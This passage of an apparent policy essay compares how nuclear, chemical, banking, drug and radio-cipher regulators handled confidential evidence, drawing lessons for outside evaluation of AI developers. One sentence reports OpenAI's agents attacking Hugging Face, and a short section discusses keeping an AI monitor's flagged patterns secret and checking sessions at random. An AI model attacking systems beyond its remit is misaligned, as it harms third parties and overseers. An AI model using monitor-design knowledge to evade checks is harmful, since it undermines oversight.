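In return, the staff can't base a safety finding on something they have only viewed. The evidence has to go on the docket, the official record of the case. Suppose an NRC engineer learns from the portal that a supplier checked its computer model against only three experiments. If this matters to the decision, she sends the company a written question, and the company's answer goes on the docket. The answer may contain trade secrets that the public can't read, but another official or a judge can later see what the NRC relied on.

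The staff also write a summary of the audit within 90 days, or before the decision if that is sooner. It lists the papers they read in enough detail for someone to find the same version, and names the people they spoke to. It can't contain a final safety conclusion. Staff can often destroy their personal notes once they have written the summary, so a doubt that an engineer had but did not pursue may go unrecorded.

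An AI evaluator could work under the same rule. It could read whatever it liked on the developer's computers, but would have to save a copy of the evidence it relied on in a permanent file that a regulator or a second evaluator could open. When METR assessed the pace of Anthropic's research, it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. The table resembles the NRC's list of papers, but there is no guarantee that anyone outside Anthropic has the evidence itself.

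In January 2012 a tube leaked in a nearly new steam generator at the San Onofre nuclear plant in California. The manufacturer, Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, wrote a confidential analysis of the cause, and Senator Barbara Boxer obtained a copy. In February 2013 she and Representative Edward Markey said it showed that Mitsubishi and the plant's owner, Southern California Edison, had known about design problems before installing the generators. Edison denied this.

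The NRC published a redacted version a month later. It showed that the designers had considered changes and rejected them because each had drawbacks, including that a change might make it harder to avoid a full licence review. Boxer's letter was partly right but left out the designers' other reasons. Edison closed the plant permanently in June, citing uncertainty about whether and when it could restart.

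### Chemical plants

Plants that hold large amounts of dangerous chemicals must tell the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) how a worst-case accident would affect the surrounding area. For a chlorine leak, for example, they estimate how far the cloud could spread and how many people live within that distance.

The EPA had planned to put these analyses online in the late 1990s. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) and other agencies objected that anyone in the world could then search anonymously for plants to attack. In August 1999 Congress temporarily exempted the analyses from freedom of information requests and told the president to weigh the security risk of putting them online against the safety benefits of disclosure. The resulting rule, *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (Federal Register, 2000), reports the government's finding that publishing some of the data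 online would increase the risk of terrorism, but that disclosure would probably lead to fewer and less severe accidents.

The compromise was a network of at least 50 reading rooms. eCFR's *Public access to paper copies of off-site consequence analysis information* sets out the conditions, which were still in force in August 2026:

- Anyone can read the paper copies, but may not remove or photocopy them. The EPA's *Federal Reading Rooms for Risk Management Plans (RMP)* page confirms that visitors may take notes.
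- A visitor who shows photo identification can read about up to ten plants a month, anywhere in the country.
- A visitor who proves where they live or work can also read about every plant in that emergency-planning district, and any plant whose worst accident could reach it.
- The government keeps the sign-in sheets for no more than three years.

The less sensitive details, such as the wind speed assumed in the analysis and the plant's safety equipment, can go online. People can also ask by internet, phone or post whether an accident might affect a particular address. Local officials may tell residents the restricted facts in their own words, as long as they don't reproduce the format of the original plan.

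About 11,500 plants were in the programme in 2023, so one person reading about ten a month would need 96 years to cover them all. The limit offers little protection against an attacker who is willing to show identification, because an attacker needs only one target. Its main effect is to prevent people from ranking every plant by how many lives it threatens. The FBI feared that terrorists would do this, but a journalist or safety researcher would also want to.

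The evidence for either side was thin. The EPA could not measure the effect of publishing the analyses because it had not published them. It relied on evidence from an older programme that made companies disclose their toxic emissions. Plants that the press had called the worst polluters later reduced their emissions more than other plants. Industry critics replied that economics and other regulations explained most of the reductions. Some of the difference may also have been due to chance, since a plant that gets attention after an unusually bad year often does better the next.

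In 2006 Paul Orum reported for the Center for American Progress, a think tank, that 284 facilities had switched to less dangerous chemicals or processes since 1999. He looked for facilities that had changed, so his survey can't show how many would have done so without any disclosure.

Even a resident who could read a plant's full analysis might miss the main danger. In April 2013, an explosion at a fertiliser plant in West, Texas, killed 15 people. The plant's plan dealt with an ammonia leak, but it did not have to cover ammonium nitrate, the chemical involved in the explosion, because that was not on the EPA's list. An AI risk report that covers only the risks named in a developer's framework could miss the main danger in the same way.

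In its proposal in the Federal Register (2026), the EPA acknowledges that the reading rooms are few and often far from the communities at risk. Most of the EPA's own rooms require an appointment, and staff may need several days to have the paper copies printed and delivered. The proposal wrongly gives the limit on what visitors may read as ten plants a year; the rule allows ten a month.

The EPA would keep the accident analyses in the reading rooms but put some other safety information online, including each plant's chemicals and accident history. It launched a website for such information in 2024. EDGI (2026), a group that tracks changes to government environmental data, reports that the EPA took the site down in April 2025. The EPA's main proposal would bring the site back without a map and let users search only by county or plant name. The agency also asked for comments on removing the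 site permanently.

EDGI objects that the EPA has not substantiated its security concern, and the EPA's own text partly supports the objection. The agency cites a database that lists no terrorist attacks on North American processing plants since the 1970s, and says it knows of no new data linking this kind of disclosure to crime. But the most sensitive analyses have been hard to get since 1999, so the absence of attacks can't show that publishing those analyses would be safe.

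### Silicon Valley Bank

Bank examiners are government staff who inspect a bank's records, question its managers and rate its condition. Their reports are confidential, and a bank normally may not publish its own rating, even a good one. One reason is that managers may be more candid in private. Another is that a bad report might lead depositors to withdraw their money all at once, which can destroy a bank that would otherwise have survived.

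Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) failed on 10 March 2023 with about $212 billion of assets. It had put its customers' deposits into bonds that lost value when interest rates rose. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, had supervised SVB and later reviewed its own failures as supervisor. According to the review's *Executive Summary*, SVB had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks.

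| Date | What happened in private |
|---|---|
| November 2021 | Examiners issued six findings about the bank's ability to pay depositors who wanted their money back |
| May 2022 | They issued three more, on the board, risk management and internal audit, that required immediate attention |
| From July 2022 | The bank repeatedly failed its own tests of whether it could survive heavy withdrawals |
| August 2022 | Supervisors lowered the bank's ratings for the first time since at least 2017 |
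| November 2022 | They told the bank that its simulations of interest-rate risk were unreliable |
| January 2023 | Staff agreed on a further downgrade, which they had not issued when the bank failed |
| February 2023 | Staff discussed the effect of rising interest rates with the Federal Reserve's Board |

The public knew none of this, but could see part of the problem in the bank's accounts. At the end of September 2022, these showed a loss of about $16 billion on bonds the bank planned to hold to maturity. The loss was roughly as large as the shareholders' entire stake, though accounting rules let the bank leave it out of its profits. A close reader could have worked out that a rush of withdrawals might ruin the bank, but not that the bank was failing its own tests for one.

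On 8 March 2023, the bank announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling bonds and needed new capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and the managers expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more the day after. The two amounts together were about 85% of the bank's deposits.

### Why knowing was not enough

Supervisors had found many of the bank's weaknesses more than a year before it failed. According to the review, they were slow to act because they sought consensus and more evidence first. In November 2021, for example, they concluded that the problems were fundamental, but hesitated to change a rating that the Federal Reserve had given only in July. Federal Reserve Board staff then let them postpone the next rating so that they could gather enough support for a downgrade, according to the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*.

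The team also spent more than seven months preparing an agreement that would have committed the bank to fixing its management, but the bank failed before receiving it. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *2022 CAMELS Exam* (2022), the letter that criticised the interest-rate simulations, deferred the new ratings to early 2023, partly to align two rating schedules.

In 2020 and 2021, the supervisors noticed weaknesses in how the bank handled interest-rate risk, but they did not issue a formal finding on it until November 2022. A separate review by the central bank's inspector general, summarised by the ABA Banking Journal, criticised them for not examining closely enough how rising rates would affect the bank's investments. A long list of findings can make a regulator look well informed even if the most urgent danger is missing from it or near the bottom.

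The review's explanation deserves some caution because the Federal Reserve was judging itself, although the staff who wrote the review had not supervised the bank. They wrote it in under seven weeks and with hindsight, as the Federal Reserve acknowledges in its *Preface* (2023). One of the review's conclusions, that looser rules after 2018 had weakened supervision, was also politically disputed. However, the Federal Reserve called the circumstances exceptional and published many of the examiners' letters and reports with the review, so outsiders could read the evidence and disagree.

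If regulators had published their findings earlier, customers might have left sooner, when the bank had more time to raise money. Publishing might also have started the run in 2022. The bank's failure is therefore weak evidence for publishing every finding, though it is good evidence that confidential findings need a deadline for action.

### Is METR like a bank examiner?

Anthropic's comparison of METR with resident bank examiners is reasonable for day-to-day access but much weaker for what happens when METR finds a problem.

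| | Bank examiners | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses them | The government | Anthropic |
| Right to see records | Set by law | Set by an agreement that excludes some material |
| Power over the company | Can order changes, limit its business or seek fines | None |
| What the public learns | Normally nothing | METR's conclusions, with Anthropic's redactions |
| Who reviews their work | Inspectors general and Congress | Nobody with a legal duty to do so |

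Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had stronger powers than METR and still acted too late, so access like an examiner's does not guarantee safety. METR's advantage is that it could tell the public if Anthropic ignored a warning, whereas an examiner who thought the central bank was moving too slowly could not have warned depositors.

The main reason for secrecy in banking also applies less strongly to AI. Customers who read a critical report about a model may cancel their subscriptions, but this is unlikely to destroy the developer within two days or make the model more dangerous. Other reasons, such as protecting trade secrets or the details of a safeguard, still apply.

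When a bank failure costs the government's deposit insurance fund a large sum, the law requires the responsible inspector general to investigate and publish a report, such as the Federal Reserve OIG's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023). By contrast, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, METR and Redwood could investigate only because OpenAI gave them access.

### Tamiflu

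In the 2000s, governments bought large stocks of the flu drug Tamiflu to prepare for a pandemic. Britain had spent £424 million on it by 2013. The case for stockpiling rested partly on a 2003 paper, funded by the drug's maker, Roche, that combined the results of ten trials. Kaiser and colleagues, some of whom worked for Roche, reported that Tamiflu reduced hospital admissions by 59% and serious chest complications by 55%. Only two of the ten trials had appeared in full in scientific journals.

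Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, had relied on this paper. In 2009 Keiji Hayashi, a Japanese paediatrician, pointed out that Cochrane's reviewers had never seen most of the trials. The reviewers asked for the data, and Roche offered it under a confidentiality agreement that would have stopped them from revealing even that the agreement existed. They refused to sign because nobody would have been able to check their conclusions against the evidence.

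The dispute lasted four years. In December 2009 the reviewers published an update that no longer endorsed the claim about complications, and Roche promised to release full study reports. These reports can run to thousands of pages and include a trial's plan, methods and detailed results, most of which journal articles leave out. At first Roche provided only parts of them. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which had received many of the reports when it assessed the drug, gave the reviewers about 25,000 pages in 2011. Roche supplied the rest in 2013, after a public campaign by the medical journal *BMJ*.

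In April 2014, Jefferson, Jones and colleagues published a review based on the study reports. Their main analysis covered 20 trials with 9,623 participants.

| Outcome in adults treated with Tamiflu | Result compared with a placebo |
|---|---|
| Time until symptoms eased | 16.8 hours shorter, or about 6.3 days instead of 7 |
| Hospital admissions | No clear difference |
| Pneumonia, mostly unconfirmed by X-ray or other tests | One fewer case for every 100 people treated |
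| Nausea | One extra case for every 28 people treated |
| Vomiting | One extra case for every 22 people treated |

Tamiflu also reduced the risk of symptomatic flu by 55% in people who took it as a precaution. Governments had heard that it reduced hospital admissions, which was the best reason to stockpile it, but the full reports did not support that claim.

Critics argued that the reviewers' test was too strict because it counted everyone treated for a flu-like illness, some of whom did not have flu. In 2015 Dobson and colleagues reanalysed nine trials using data on individual patients. Among people with confirmed flu, 0.6% of those on Tamiflu went to hospital, compared with 1.7% of those on a placebo. Roche paid for this study through a grant that gave it no control over the analysis.

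The Cochrane reviewers replied that doctors usually have to decide on treatment before they know whether a patient has flu. They also suspected that the drug interferes with the antibody tests used to confirm an infection. If so, the treated and untreated patients who tested positive would not be comparable.

The two results are closer than they look. About two-thirds of the patients in such trials had flu. If Tamiflu cut their risk of hospital admission by 1.1 percentage points and did nothing for the other patients, the average reduction would be about 0.7 points. Jefferson and colleagues estimated a reduction of 0.15 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a reduction of 0.91 to an increase of 0.78. That interval includes a 0.7-point reduction, so their data could not rule out the benefit Dobson and colleagues reported. The trials were poorly suited to measuring an effect on admissions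 because most involved fairly healthy people who seldom needed a hospital.

After the reports were released, the two sides still disagreed, but they could argue about the same trials and how to analyse them. Before 2013, doctors and governments had to decide whether to trust Roche's summary. If the reviewers had signed the confidentiality agreement, they might have reached the same conclusion years earlier, but readers would have had to trust the reviewers instead of Roche.

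In October 2014 the European Medicines Agency (EMA) decided to publish the clinical reports that companies submit with new applications to sell a medicine. A company can propose redactions, but the agency decides whether to accept them. It published the first reports in October 2016 and later reported that it had redacted commercial information on about 0.01% of pages in the first year. The EMA suspended most publication in 2018, when Britain's departure from the EU forced it to move from London to Amsterdam. It made an exception for Covid-19 medicines and began to resume the wider policy in September 2023.

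Drug companies had warned that publishing clinical reports would help their competitors, but the low rate of redaction suggests that most pages contain little that a regulator would accept as a commercial secret. AI companies' risk reports may contain more, since they sometimes describe training methods that a rival could copy at once, whereas drugs are usually patented. But nobody will know how much more until someone other than the developer decides what to redact.

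### Secret radio ciphers

Police, ambulance services, armies and railways in more than 100 countries use a radio standard called TETRA. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) introduced it in the 1990s with secret encryption methods. Equipment makers could get the designs if they signed a nondisclosure agreement. Independent researchers could not study the designs and publish what they found, so customers had to trust ETSI and the manufacturers.

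In July 2023 three researchers at Midnight Blue, a Dutch security firm, announced that they had extracted the ciphers from a radio they had bought second-hand. One cipher, TEA1, appeared to use keys 80 bits long but shortened them internally to 32 bits. An eavesdropper therefore had to try only about 4.3 billion keys, which an ordinary computer could do in about a minute. Trying every 80-bit key would take more than 380 million years at 100 million keys a second.

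ETSI denied that the weakness was a deliberate back door. It said export controls had determined the strength of the cipher, which it had designed for wide sale abroad. This explains the weakness but not why customers had to learn about it from outside researchers. Some officials already knew that exported TETRA equipment offered limited protection. Kim Zetter reported in *Wired* on a leaked US diplomatic cable from 2006, which described a manufacturer reassuring US officials that the encryption it planned to sell to Iran was weaker than 40 bits.

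The NDAs mainly kept the weakness from users, who might have bought different equipment or added another layer of encryption. A determined attacker could still buy a radio and do what the researchers did. The researchers first told the Dutch authorities of the problems in 2021, then waited about a year and a half before publishing so that manufacturers and users could prepare. ETSI introduced new ciphers during that time.

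In November 2023 ETSI announced that it would publish both the old and new ciphers, but some users still depended on secret designs. In 2025 the same firm reported that an extra layer of encryption, sold for especially sensitive communications, could also use far shorter keys than it appeared to.

Publishing a cipher is safer than publishing the design of an AI monitor. A good cipher stays secure even when everyone knows how it works, because each user still has a secret key. The US government chose its main modern cipher, AES, after a public competition in which researchers tried to break the candidates. A monitor's list of flagged patterns has no such key, but if a monitor checks sessions at random, the random choice protects it as a key would.

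### Design features that separate the cases

These industries differ in who decides what stays secret, whether critics can read it, and what happens if nobody acts on the evidence.

| | Who decides what stays secret | Can critics read it? | What happens if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | The NRC, after the company explains the harm | Sometimes, as parties to a hearing | The new design does not get approval |
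| Chemical plants | Congress and federal agencies | Yes, but only a few plants at a time | The plant keeps operating |
| Banking | The bank's supervisors | No | The bank keeps operating |
| Tamiflu before 2013 | Mostly Roche | Only on Roche's terms, until the EMA released some reports | The drug stays on sale |
| TETRA before 2023 | ETSI | No | The radios stay in use |

The last column may matter as much as the rules on secrecy. A nuclear company that withholds evidence from the NRC delays its own project, but SVB could keep operating while its supervisors collected more evidence, and Roche could keep selling Tamiflu while the reviewers waited. Similarly, AI developers in the United States can release a model before an evaluator has seen everything it asked for. A contract could require them to delay a release until the evaluator reports that it has the records it needs.

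It also helps if the people who keep a secret do not benefit from it. Roche had a commercial interest in keeping the trial reports confidential, and the companies that made TETRA radios had no reason to disclose that a cipher was weak. Neither the NRC nor the EMA makes money from redactions, although both face some industry pressure.

The comparison can't show how often confidential review fails. Tamiflu, TETRA and SVB are well known because something went wrong and the evidence came out. Suppose 100 confidential arrangements each concealed a serious flaw. Expert readers quietly fixed 80 of the flaws, 15 stayed secret and unfixed, and five became scandals. Someone who studied only the known cases would find five failures and no successes, although confidential review had succeeded 80 times and failed 20 times.

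Unlike the other examples, the nuclear and chemical ones mainly describe rules. They may look better partly because a written procedure doesn't record the times staff ignored it. This evidence therefore doesn't show that the NRC's docket led to a good safety record, or that confidentiality alone caused SVB's collapse.

Comparisons within a single case are more reliable. The Tamiflu trials did not change between 2003 and 2014, but the claim about hospital admissions looked much weaker once independent reviewers had read the full reports. TEA1 was equally weak before and after 2023, when its users learned of the weakness. Each comparison shows that secrecy hid something important, but not how often that happens. Measuring that would take a randomised experiment like the one on auditors in Gujarat, and nobody has run one on secrecy rules.
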